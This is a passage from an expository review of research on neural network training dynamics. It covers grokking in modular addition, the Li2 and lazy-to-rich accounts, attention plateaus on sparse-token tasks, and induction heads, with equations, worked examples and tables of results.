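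The exponent alone does not identify the mechanism, because the formula of Ren and colleagues also gives 1/3 if β = 0.6. The quantization model is easier to test because it links two exponents. From the measured exponent of 0.083 for model size, it predicts about 0.077 for training time, far below 1/3. This comparison is only rough, because Michaud and colleagues fitted the average loss, whereas Liu and colleagues first subtracted the part that training cannot remove. Different mechanisms may also dominate at different stages of training. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 derived from language statistics match early training, and the steeper one-third law applies later.

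In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a small model that learns features in sequence has an exponent that depends on the data. When the same model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the exponent is close to 1 for all the data distributions tested.

A more direct test is to split the loss into parts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides each change in loss among individual examples and individual directions in weight space, then groups examples with similar curves. The method was first applied to a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 35.5 per cent of the groups, the loss along one direction changed abruptly after step 1,000, when the total loss had already flattened. One group consisted almost entirely of sums that require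 carrying a digit. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed no such late changes and did not separate the sums with carrying from the rest.

A second model, trained on English Wikipedia, also showed sudden changes along single directions, such as when predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results support the idea that sudden changes can occur during training even when the overall loss curve is smooth. However, the ordinary loss on the same examples often remained smooth too, so a sudden change along one direction need not mean that the model suddenly acquired an ability. The two models had only 9 and 40 million parameters, and the method is hard to apply to large language models because it requires frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations of the loss curvature.

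## Modular addition: which frequencies win and why test accuracy rises late

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers x and y between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of x + y after division by p. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 12 gives 4. As with parity, one input alone doesn't help, because knowing only x rules out no answers. Networks learn to solve the task with waves of different frequencies. All frequencies are equally useful, unlike the features in Ren and colleagues' target, which differed in strength. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron learns. Modular arithmetic is also the standard setting for studying grokking, the late rise in test accuracy.

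### How waves add up to the right answer

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network with 512 neurons, trained on all 529 pairs (x, y) for p = 23. Each neuron has an input weight θ[x] for every number x and an output weight ξ[j] for every answer j. It computes ReLU(θ[x] + θ[y]), multiplies this value by ξ[j], and adds the result to the score of answer j.

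After training, the weights of every neuron followed two cosine curves:

θ[j] = α·cos(ωj + φ) and ξ[j] = β·cos(ωj + ψ), with ω = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the neuron's frequency, the number of cycles the curve completes between 0 and p. For p = 23 there are 11 different frequencies. The magnitudes α and β set the heights of the two curves, and the phases φ and ψ shift them sideways. The output phase was always twice the input phase, ψ = 2φ.

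This doubling is easiest to understand for a neuron that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. The square of cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) contains the product of the two waves, and

2·cos(ωx + φ)·cos(ωy + φ) = cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y))

The first term on the right is a wave in the sum x + y, with phase 2φ. Its product with an output wave of the same phase includes the term cos(ω(x + y − j))/2, which is largest when j is the right answer.

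Each neuron also produces terms that depend on φ and favour wrong answers. They cancel if many neurons share a frequency and their phases cover the circle evenly, much as individual biases cancel in a large vote. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies are equally common as well, the score of answer j is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·[j = 2x] + (p/4)·[j = 2y]

where a bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the right answer 8 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The gaps widen as the weights grow, until the softmax gives the right answer nearly all the probability.

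To test how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess.

They also tested whether the argument for squares applies to ReLU by replacing the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with x², x⁴ or |x| and fell to about 4 per cent, the chance level, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and only the |x|/2 term contributes to the answer because the x/2 term cancels across neurons.

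### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, so a neuron with random weights starts out with a bit of every frequency. For each frequency, let D be the difference 2φ − ψ, taken modulo 2π. The misalignment is the smaller of D and 2π − D, which lies between 0 and π. While the network's output is close to zero, gradient flow gives

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D

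dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dD/dt = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

He and colleagues derive these versions in their proofs. Their main text instead has a minus sign in the last bracket and defines the misalignment as the larger of the two values. Both differences seem to be slips.

The equations for each frequency in a neuron contain no other frequency and no other neuron, so each frequency develops independently. The factor cos D makes better-aligned frequencies grow faster, and the bracket in the last equation makes those with larger magnitudes align faster, so growth and alignment speed each other up. If the misalignment D is above π/2, cos D is negative and the magnitudes shrink until D falls below π/2.

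Suppose frequencies A and B start with the same magnitudes, α = β, and with misalignments of 0.1 and 1.5. The cosines are 0.995 and 0.071, so A starts growing 14 times as fast as B. Solving the equations gives the following values, with time as a share of the time at which A would become infinite and β as a multiple of its starting value:

| Time | β of A | Misalignment of A | β of B | Misalignment of B |
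|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 58% | 2 | 0.007 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 92% | 10 | below 0.001 | 3.1 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 100 | below 0.001 | 4.2 | 0.007 |

B is soon well aligned too and would become infinite only 19 per cent later than A. But a neuron's output is a product of three weights, two from the input side and one from the output side, so growth is faster than exponential. Even a short delay therefore leaves B much smaller than A.

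He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting magnitudes and misalignment. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. This takes time of order log(p)/(p·κ), where κ is the starting magnitude. With 11 frequencies, the smallest misalignment averages π/12, or about 0.26. Each frequency is equally likely to win, so each should dominate about 47 of the 512 neurons.

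*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a follow-up paper by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers the opposite case, in which alignment is perfect and the starting magnitudes differ. The frequency with the largest starting magnitude then wins. In an ordinary random start, both magnitude and alignment vary. The evidence for this case comes from simulations, in which a larger magnitude and a smaller misalignment both helped a frequency win.

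### Where the proofs apply

The proofs about training assume very small starting weights, a quadratic activation and a training set that contains all p² pairs. Although the weights grow during training, alignment finishes while they are still small enough for the equations to hold. The product α²·β·sin D stays constant, so the misalignment D shrinks as the magnitudes α and β grow. For D to fall from 1.5 to 0.01, β has to grow less than fourfold.

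For ReLU, He and colleagues analyse only a single gradient step. The step mostly strengthens a neuron's main frequency, but some of the change goes to multiples of that frequency, with the r-th multiple's share shrinking like 1/r². In simulations, neurons kept their main frequency and acquired small amounts of others.

The quadratic activation is easier to analyse, but it often makes training unstable. The few neurons with the best starting alignment grow so much faster than the rest that they dominate the network's output. This fast growth gives each neuron one clear frequency, but it can also destroy the balance between neurons that the vote depends on.

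The follow-up extends the single-frequency result from modular addition to every finite group, which is a finite set with an operation that behaves like addition or like carrying out one permutation after another. Building blocks called irreducible representations replace the frequencies, and each neuron almost surely converges to one of them. This suggests that the waves come from the structure of the task and aren't specific to addition.

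*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume the waves from the start by describing the weights in terms of frequencies. It instead derives the Fourier structure from statistics of the data.

The random start also matters less if some frequencies are stronger in the data. The experiments above represent each number by a one-hot vector, which contains all frequencies equally. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead encoded the numbers modulo 20 with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, strongest first, with a saddle point before each.

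### Three stages of grokking

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a network on a random 75 per cent of the pairs for p = 23, leaving the rest to test whether it generalised. They set weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, to 2.0.

The network memorised the training set in the first 2,200 steps or so. Since it adds θ[x] and θ[y], it always gives the same answer to x + y and y + x. Some pairs appeared in the training set in both orders, so they counted twice in the gradient. The network learned these first, and around step 1,000 its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero. It then memorised those as well, and test accuracy rose to about 70 per cent.

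The network had not yet generalised. In a random split of this size, about 72 per cent of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and the network failed completely on the others. But most of its neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise from the other frequencies.

Between the end of memorisation and about step 10,000, the overall size of the weights kept growing, the weaker frequencies in each neuron faded, and the test loss fell sharply. After step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay became the main influence. The weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100 per cent.

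He and colleagues conclude that weight decay produces generalisation by removing the weaker frequencies, which the network had used to memorise. They infer this from the timing of the changes, and the proofs do not cover it. In the follow-up, they list a rigorous analysis of grokking with separate training and test sets as an open problem.

Other experiments confirm that the strength of weight decay matters. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with 12,000 weights on 80 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 10, ten times at each setting. Two of the ten runs grokked without weight decay, nine at 0.1, and none at 1.0, where weight decay pulled the weights towards zero so strongly that the model could not learn. The useful range depends on the set-up, since the network for p = 23 generalised at 2.0.

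### Li2: the output layer fits first

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives weight decay a different role. Its theory is called Li2, after three stages of learning (lazy, independent and interactive). In this theory, grokking happens because the hidden layer receives a useful error signal only after the output layer has begun to fit the data.

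In the lazy stage, the hidden weights barely move, and the output layer fits the training labels using the hidden neurons' random features. The signal that reaches the hidden layer is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights. At first this signal is noise, because the output weights are random. As training adjusts these weights, the signal begins to reflect the labels, but it disappears once the fit is perfect because the error is then zero.

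Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, because it keeps pulling the output weights towards zero. For weight decay of strength λ, with K hidden neurons and n training examples, the signal settles at a size roughly proportional to

λ/(K·n)

if λ is small. Feature learning after the fit therefore runs about twice as fast with twice the weight decay, and hardly at all in an extremely wide network.

In the independent stage, the error signal for each neuron depends only on that neuron's own activation. Tian proves that its weights w then climb an energy function

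E(w) = ½·‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

X contains the training inputs, σ(Xw) is the neuron's activation on each of them, and Ỹ contains the labels, shifted to average zero. When every answer is equally common, we can calculate the energy by adding up the neuron's activation over all pairs with the same answer, subtracting the average of these totals from each, squaring the differences and taking half their sum. The energy is high if the neuron is much more active for some answers than for others. The length of w is fixed at 1 so that larger weights alone cannot raise the energy.

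A linear neuron always has zero energy on the full set of pairs, because every x and every y occurs exactly once with each answer, which makes the neuron's total output the same for every answer. With a quadratic activation and odd p, the peaks of the energy function are exactly the weight vectors with a single frequency, and they are all equally high. For p = 71, such a neuron has 36 times the energy of one whose weights single out one particular pair. Both theories therefore predict neurons with one frequency each. The energy function shows which features are possible, and the equations for magnitude and misalignment show which one a neuron will learn from a given initialization.

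In the interactive stage, neurons begin to affect each other, and those with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, the error signal keeps peaks only at the missing ones. This resembles Ren and colleagues' result that a learned feature no longer attracts other neurons. This change in the error signal gives a network with few neurons a better chance of covering all frequencies than the random start alone.

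### How much data the peaks need

With only part of the pairs, the energy function changes shape, and its peaks may move or vanish. Tian proves that the single-frequency peaks survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the training set is a random sample of at least

n = constant × p·log(p/δ)

pairs. There are p² pairs in total, so the share the network needs shrinks roughly like log(p)/p. If the constant were 1 and δ were ignored, the share would be 6 per cent for p = 71 and 4 per cent for p = 127. In simulations, the boundary between memorisation and generalisation followed the predicted curve, though the constant seems to be well above 1.

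For p = 127, training on 20 per cent of the pairs was only just enough for the network to generalise, and the result depended on the Adam optimiser's learning rate. At 0.001 and 0.002, the network found single-frequency features and generalised. At 0.005, it memorised, and its neurons reached a much higher energy. So with little data, the highest energy peaks can correspond to memorisation, and small steps help because they keep a neuron near a lower peak that generalises.

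Tian tested the role of weight decay with p = 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 2,016 training pairs (40 per cent of all pairs). In results averaged over 15 runs, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. The output weights changed a lot first, and then the hidden weights did. Around the 100th pass through the training set, the error signal to the hidden layer was larger with weight decay than without, as the theory requires.

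Another test removed the noise in the early error signal by starting all output weights at zero. The hidden layer then learned its features sooner. In deeper networks with scarce data, this cut training time by up to a factor of ten, for example from 1,000 epochs to 100.

These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but Li2 does not predict how long grokking takes. Tian notes that the analysis leaves out the transitions between stages. The analysis also uses squared error, while He and colleagues used cross-entropy, under which the error never quite reaches zero.

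The two accounts also differ on the state of the hidden layer after memorisation. In Li2 its features are still close to random, but in the run with p = 23 most neurons already had a dominant frequency. Differences in the loss, the optimiser and the share of training pairs could explain this. The more the hidden layer learns during memorisation, the less weight decay is needed to start feature learning and the more it can act by cleaning up existing features.

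### The move from lazy to feature learning

The main rival to Li2 does not give weight decay a central role. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network groks if it starts in the lazy regime and leaves it late. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the output depends almost linearly on their changes:

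output ≈ starting output + Σ (change in weight) × (starting slope of the output in that weight)

In the lazy regime, the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialization act as fixed features, so the network performs a kind of linear regression. With many weights, this can fit the training set without learning any feature of the task. In the rich regime, training changes the features.

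According to Kumar and colleagues, late generalisation needs three conditions:

- The starting features fit the labels badly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training loss and test loss fall together.
- The network begins in the lazy regime.

They found evidence that the same transition controls grokking in one-layer transformers, in networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and in networks that learn to imitate another network. *Position* (2025), which supports this view, reports that several ways of leaving the lazy regime early, such as starting with smaller weights, also removed the delay. On this account, grokking results largely from starting the weights at a bad scale.

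Several papers have tried to prove parts of this account. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through other solutions that fit the training data, towards smaller weights. Weight decay drives this drift, so the slow phase lasts for a time proportional to 1/λ. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves the whole sequence from overfitting to generalisation, but only for ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. According to the paper, a rigorous proof for networks that move from the lazy to the rich regime is an open problem.

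*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the size of the weights. Weight decay shrinks weights by a fixed percentage per step, so the time needed to get from a memorising solution with large weights to a generalising one with small weights grows with the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If the two solutions are about the same size, there should be no delay. This fits the paper's experiments on sparse parity, where training and test accuracy rose together, but Barak and colleagues observed grokking on the same task.

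Grokking does not seem to require weight decay in general. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that it can occur without weight decay in a simpler model, and Kumar and colleagues also observed this. Tian argues that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary. If the output layer fits slowly, as it may under plain gradient descent, the hidden layer can receive enough of the signal before the error disappears.

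### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits both Li2 and the lazy-to-rich account. Both imply that very wide networks hardly learn features and that small starting weights shorten the delay. A delay proportional to 1/λ would not distinguish them either, because it follows from both the weak error signal in Li2 and the slow drift towards smaller weights. These two processes overlap mathematically, because once the output layer has settled under weight decay, the error signal changes the hidden features in exactly the direction that lets smaller output weights fit the same data.

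A better test is to multiply the network's output by a constant factor. If grokking is an escape from the lazy regime, a large factor should lengthen the delay, because it makes the network lazier, as in the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced. Under Li2, if the output weights start small, a factor somewhat above 1 should shorten the delay because it strengthens the useful part of the early error signal, and only a very large factor should do harm.

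Published accounts of the existing results conflict. Tian cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a larger output factor speeds up grokking, while *Position* lists a smaller output among the ways to remove the delay. An experiment varying the factor over a wide range, with weight decay and the starting weights held fixed, could resolve the disagreement.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured when the hidden features become useful, independently of the network's own output layer, for addition modulo 31. At regular points in training, they fitted a separate output layer to the current hidden features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. They never put this layer into the network, so it did not affect training.

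They ran this experiment 20 times with 512 hidden neurons and looked at steps 4,500 to 12,000. The network got every training pair right throughout, and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, yet test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent. The separate output layer reached 90 per cent more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the hidden features were good enough for high test accuracy long before the network's own output layer used them fully.

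Part of the delay in these runs thus came after feature learning, so neither a late escape from the lazy regime nor a weak error signal to the hidden layer explains that part. The result may depend on the optimiser, which was related to Muon and took steps of fixed length however small the gradient was. Ordinary gradient descent would move the weights much less while the gradient is small. Repeating the measurement on the networks with p = 23 and p = 71 would show whether their hidden features were already useful when memorisation ended.

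## Learning to attend to the one relevant token

Both inputs always matter in modular addition, but the next word in a long text may depend on a single word hundreds of positions earlier. At the start of training, a transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so the relevant word makes up only a tiny share of what an attention head passes on. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) reduced this situation to two equations that show how the plateau length depends on the data.

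### A task with one relevant token

Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token consists of d random numbers with variance 1/d. The target is W\*x_T, where x_T is the last token and W\* is a fixed matrix. The other T − 1 tokens are noise, so a model has to learn to attend to the last token and multiply it by W\*.

The model is a simplified single attention head. It has one trainable score per position instead of query-key weights, and a trainable matrix W instead of value-output weights. The scores do not depend on the tokens' content, so the head can only learn which positions to attend to.

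All scores and W start at zero. The scores of the irrelevant positions then stay equal to each other, and W only grows in the direction of W\*. Two numbers are enough to describe training. The attention advantage Δa is the score of the relevant token minus the score of any other. The learned mapping w measures how much of W\* the model has acquired, and ends at √d. The share of attention on the relevant token is

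α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)·e^(−Δa))

and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α)·[w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

The terms with √d − αw are the useful signal, and the terms with T − 1 in the denominator come from the irrelevant tokens.

While w is zero, the output is zero wherever the head attends, so the gradient of the loss with respect to Δa is zero. The gradient with respect to w is nonzero but small, 1/(√d·T), because the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the average. Once w is above zero, more attention to the relevant token reduces the error, so Δa starts to grow. That increases α, which makes w grow faster.

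The two-weight model has the same kind of feedback, but its plateau comes from small starting weights, whereas this one comes from spreading attention over T tokens. A larger random W would hardly shorten this plateau, because a random matrix in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to W\*. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by training the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent from a random W, with T = d = 256. The loss, the attention and the learned mapping all followed the two equations closely.

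### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, we can replace the equations by their linear approximation. With r = 1/(√d·T), and without terms that are negligible for large T and d, it reads

dw/dt = r(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = r·w

The solution is w = sinh(rt) and Δa = cosh(rt) − 1, two functions that both soon grow like e^(rt)/2. The loss, which starts at ½, becomes ½(1 − r·sinh(2rt)). Setting this equal to ½(1 − ε) gives the time at which the loss has fallen by a share ε, approximately

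(√d·T/2) · ln(ε·√d·T)

The full derivation has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which adds less than 10 per cent to the times below. The time grows roughly in proportion to the sequence length T and to the square root of the dimension d. For d = 64 and ε = 0.8, the formula gives about 16,600 units of time at T = 512 and 7,600 at T = 256.

The formula gets the scaling roughly right, but these times are about three times too long. The linear approximation leaves out the softmax, under which α grows like e^Δa/T as long as it is small. With this factor restored, the equations for the plateau become

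dw/dt = r·e^Δa and dΔa/dt = r·w·e^Δa

Dividing one by the other shows that Δa = w²/2. The mapping w then grows faster than exponentially and would become infinite at time √(π/2)·√d·T, or about 1.25·√d·T. That is 5,100 for T = 512. A numerical solution of the original two equations for the same case gives:

| Time | w, as a share of its final value | Attention on the relevant token | Loss, as a share of its start |
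|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 14% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 24% | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| 5,200 | 31% | 4% | 97% |
| 5,350 | 81% | 93% | 6% |

At time 5,000, the loss has dropped by less than one per cent, although attention on the relevant token has grown more than sixfold. By about time 5,300, the loss has fallen by 80 per cent. The power law Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their own simulations, 1.51·T^0.99·d^0.49, gives a time of about 5,600. Its exponents are very close to 1 and ½ and show no sign of a logarithmic factor.

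### Two kinds of repetition

If the plateau is long because the relevant token is diluted, repeating that token should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish two ways that text repeats information.

In-context repetition means that the relevant token occurs several times in the same sequence, like a name in a biography. With B copies, the head starts with a share B/T of its attention on relevant tokens, and the plateau length becomes proportional to

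√d·T/B

so four copies make it about four times shorter. Simulations matched this almost exactly, with an exponent of −0.99 for B.

Cross-sample repetition means that the same information recurs across the training set, like facts about a famous person. In the model, a fixed special token replaces the relevant token with probability p. The plateau length is then proportional to

√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

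For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the denominator is about 4, so the plateau is again about four times shorter. If the special token appears every time, the plateau's length no longer depends on d, because the model only needs to learn what W\* does to one vector.

Cross-sample repetition also makes the loss leave its plateau earlier on data without any repetition. The model quickly learns the part of W\* that applies to the special token, which is enough to increase attention to the relevant position. That attention strengthens the signal for learning the rest of W\*. The advantage is temporary because the model sees fewer examples of other tokens and so takes longer to learn the remaining parts of W\* precisely.

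### Larger transformers and other optimisers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads on a harder version of the task. The position of the relevant token changed from sequence to sequence, and an extra number in each token marked whether it was relevant. With Adam as the optimiser, the loss still had a plateau and a sharp drop. The plateau length in steps followed

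0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80)

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau 1.7 times longer, while the theory predicts 2 times. Doubling the dimension makes it 2.4 times longer, while the theory predicts 1.4 times. Cross-sample repetition also shortened the plateau, but the reduction did not follow a power law.

Further experiments show where some of the difference comes from:

| Set-up | Exponent of d | Exponent of T |
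|---|---|---|
| Theory (gradient flow) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One layer and one head, stochastic gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer and one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Marked token, random position, Adam | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Marked token, fixed position, Adam | 1.22 | 0.29 |

The optimiser made the largest difference. Adam was almost 100 times faster than stochastic gradient descent on the hardest versions of the task, and it was less sensitive to sequence length. This is probably because spreading attention over many tokens shrinks the gradients but not Adam's steps. With stochastic gradient descent, the exponent of T is close to the theoretical value of 1. The exponent of d is far above ½ in every transformer, which the theory does not explain.

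Keeping the relevant token in a fixed position also weakened the dependence on T, whether or not the token was marked. The transformer seems to have learned the position and ignored the marker. The number of layers hardly mattered, and quadrupling the number of heads made the plateau about 25 per cent longer, although Zucchet and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate to each size. In the linear attention model of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, by contrast, more heads shortened the later plateaus. Extra heads in that model make it more likely that one of them starts ahead, which helps little when the plateau comes from dilution.

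### Associative recall

The regression task does not resemble language, so Zucchet and colleagues turned to associative recall, a common test of whether a model can use information from its context. The model reads a list of pairs, such as "A X, B Y, C Z", then the first member of one pair, such as "B", and must answer with its partner, "Y". The pairs are new in every sequence, so memorising them does not help. Transformers usually solve the task with an induction head, which needs sharply focused attention in two layers.

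They trained a four-layer transformer and recorded the number of steps it took to reach 5 per cent accuracy. This number followed

0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary size made the wait before the model learned the task 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. The vocabulary size corresponds to the dimension d. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that its exponent is low because the transformer can pass tokens along the direct route around each layer and so has less of the mapping to learn. They suspect that the exponent for pairs, 2.25, is high because two attention patterns must develop together and dilution slows both. Attention in the two layers did rise at the same time, in a single transition. But they did not test whether the exponents for the two patterns add up to 2.25, so they have measured this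 value but not derived it.

Repetition sped up learning here too. The ability appeared up to about four times sooner when the query occurred several times in the context, and up to about twice as soon when two particular words served as the query more often than others. Both speedups were measured on tests without any repetition. The theory would suggest the larger effect of in-context repetition, because sequence length mattered more than vocabulary size in this task.

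Too much repetition made the model worse on ordinary sequences, although it always sped up learning on the training data. If the query appears two or more times in the context, a model can get the answer right by choosing the most frequent partner, but this shortcut fails when every pair occurs once. In some of these runs, test accuracy rose again late in training, as in grokking, probably because the training data still contained a few sequences without repetition. The theory only describes how fast the training loss falls, so it does not cover the risk of lower accuracy on ordinary sequences. The results suggest using a moderate amount of repetition to make an ability appear early, but the right amount has to be found by experiment.

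### Do the output weights have to come first?

In the equations for w and Δa, the slope for attention is zero until the mapping has begun to form. Han and Ghoshdastidar rely on the same order in their proof about detecting a symbol in strings of any length. They train the output weights for one step, then attention for one step, then the output weights again. Their model has one attention score and one output weight for each of the d possible symbols. With even attention, a single occurrence of the symbol contributes one fiftieth of the average in a string of 50 symbols, and even less in longer strings, so output weights alone cannot separate the two classes reliably.

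All weights start at zero, and each of the three phases freezes the part it does not train. The first step raises the output weight of the target symbol above those of the other symbols, and the attention step then moves nearly all attention to that symbol wherever it occurs. For 50 symbols and a final loss of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step size above 21,000, even with the largest permitted step size for the output weights. This single step replaces what would normally be a long period of joint training, so the proof explains why training the output weights before attention works but does not predict the length of a plateau.

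Ordinary training of both parts together showed the same order. With 50 symbols, attention began to shift noticeably only at step 31, when the output weights had separated, and the shift was nearly complete by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar compared training plans on six tasks, including a version of regression with one relevant token. The three-phase plan matched joint training on five of them. On a simplified induction task, the three-phase plan reached perfect accuracy, while a single attention step followed by output training reached 26 per cent.

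The exception was a task in which a string must contain two particular symbols. Joint training reached 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for the three-phase plan and 94 per cent for training attention alone. This model had four heads with random output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some of these weights favoured a target symbol from the start, so attention received a useful gradient immediately. The order therefore seems to depend on the output weights starting out uninformative, and it may matter less in wide models, where some head is likely to start with a useful bias. Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove that with as many heads as symbols, output weights alone can solve the original task if each head starts out attending to a different symbol.

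### After the drop

In the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, after the loss has fallen, the mapping w adjusts quickly to the relevant token's share of attention, but the last bit of attention to the other tokens disappears slowly. A softmax never gives one token a share of exactly 1, so Δa keeps growing without limit. It grows only logarithmically with time, and the remaining loss shrinks in inverse proportion to time.

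Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher*, prove the same rate for a much wider range of targets. Their target, called the teacher, computes each output position by averaging K of the D input positions and applying a fixed matrix to the average, with or without a simple nonlinear function. This form includes some convolutional layers, graph networks, and the task with one relevant token (K = 1). A one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position learns both which positions to average and which matrix to apply.

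Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and updates them together throughout training. The proof has three steps, which, unlike those in Han and Ghoshdastidar's plan, are steps in the argument rather than stages of training. It first shows that the weights keep a fixed form, so that three numbers describe them completely. It then tracks these numbers, and finally converts their values into a loss. The upper and lower bounds on the loss both shrink in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so no sharper analysis could give a faster rate in this setting. The theorem assumes long sequences, normally distributed inputs and exact averages over the data, and it only applies after a number of training steps proportional to K·D².

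In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the first layer of a network trained on handwritten digits as the teacher. The transformer learned the right attention pattern except at the edges of the images. The patches there are almost always blank, so attending to the wrong ones doesn't change the loss, and training has no signal to correct the pattern.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) finds that the relative learning speed of the query-key and value-output weights determines whether attention keeps concentrating or settles early. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' derivation that attention stops changing when the decoder learns fast. Concentrated attention does not prove that only one token matters. In a simplified model of an attention head, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that gradient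 flow favours putting all attention on one token even though many other solutions exist.

### Several relevant positions and several heads

If a target depends on several positions, each of a transformer's heads can attend to a different one. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how heads learn to do this. In its data, each token depends on the previous twelve, which are split into three groups of four, and the most recent group has the strongest influence.

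By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one of them had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The loss fell in three stages. When all groups were equally important, it fell in only two, because the model learned one group first and the other two together.

Yüksel and colleagues explain the first stage with a simplified regression task, in which value weights and attention change together. Heads that start equal all converge to the most important position and contribute equally to the answer. Small random differences between them grow at most exponentially, so the heads stay together for a time that depends on the logarithm of those differences. When the attention scores started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and the model never learned a second group.

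When a head begins to switch from the first position to the second, its value weights change before its attention does. For a while, it applies the second position's mapping to the first position. The other heads cancel this error by learning the negative of the new mapping, and the cancellation fades as the head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary cancellation in a small transformer. Their theorems cover each stage separately and assume a suitable starting point for each, so they do not show when a head will switch.

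The number of stages also depended on the amount of data. With 600 training sequences, the model learned the first two groups and almost ignored the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds a sharper effect for heads that copy a token. With softmax attention, the best solution jumps directly from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, so the ability appears suddenly as the amount of data grows rather than as training continues.

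## Induction heads, which need two attention layers to fit together

In text, often only the context identifies the token that matters, unlike in the task with one relevant token, where a fixed position or a marker identifies it. If a name has appeared before, the word that followed it is a good guess for the next word. Transformers make this guess with an induction head, a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Neither head helps much with this guess without the other, so researchers have studied the circuit closely as a possible cause of sudden learning in real language models.

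### The circuit on a short sequence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains the circuit with the sequence A B C A B. The best guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and adds a copy of that token to the position's vector. A head in the second layer then compares the current token, B, with these copies:

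| Position | Token | Copy added by the first layer | Does the copy match B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

The second head attends to position 3 and passes on the token there, which raises the score of C.

Without the copies, the second head could only match B with the earlier B at position 2, and it would pass on B. If the model had the copies but no second head, the information at position 5 would include that A came before B. This may help if "A B" has a typical continuation in the training data, but it doesn't show what followed B earlier in this sequence.

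### A sudden change in language models

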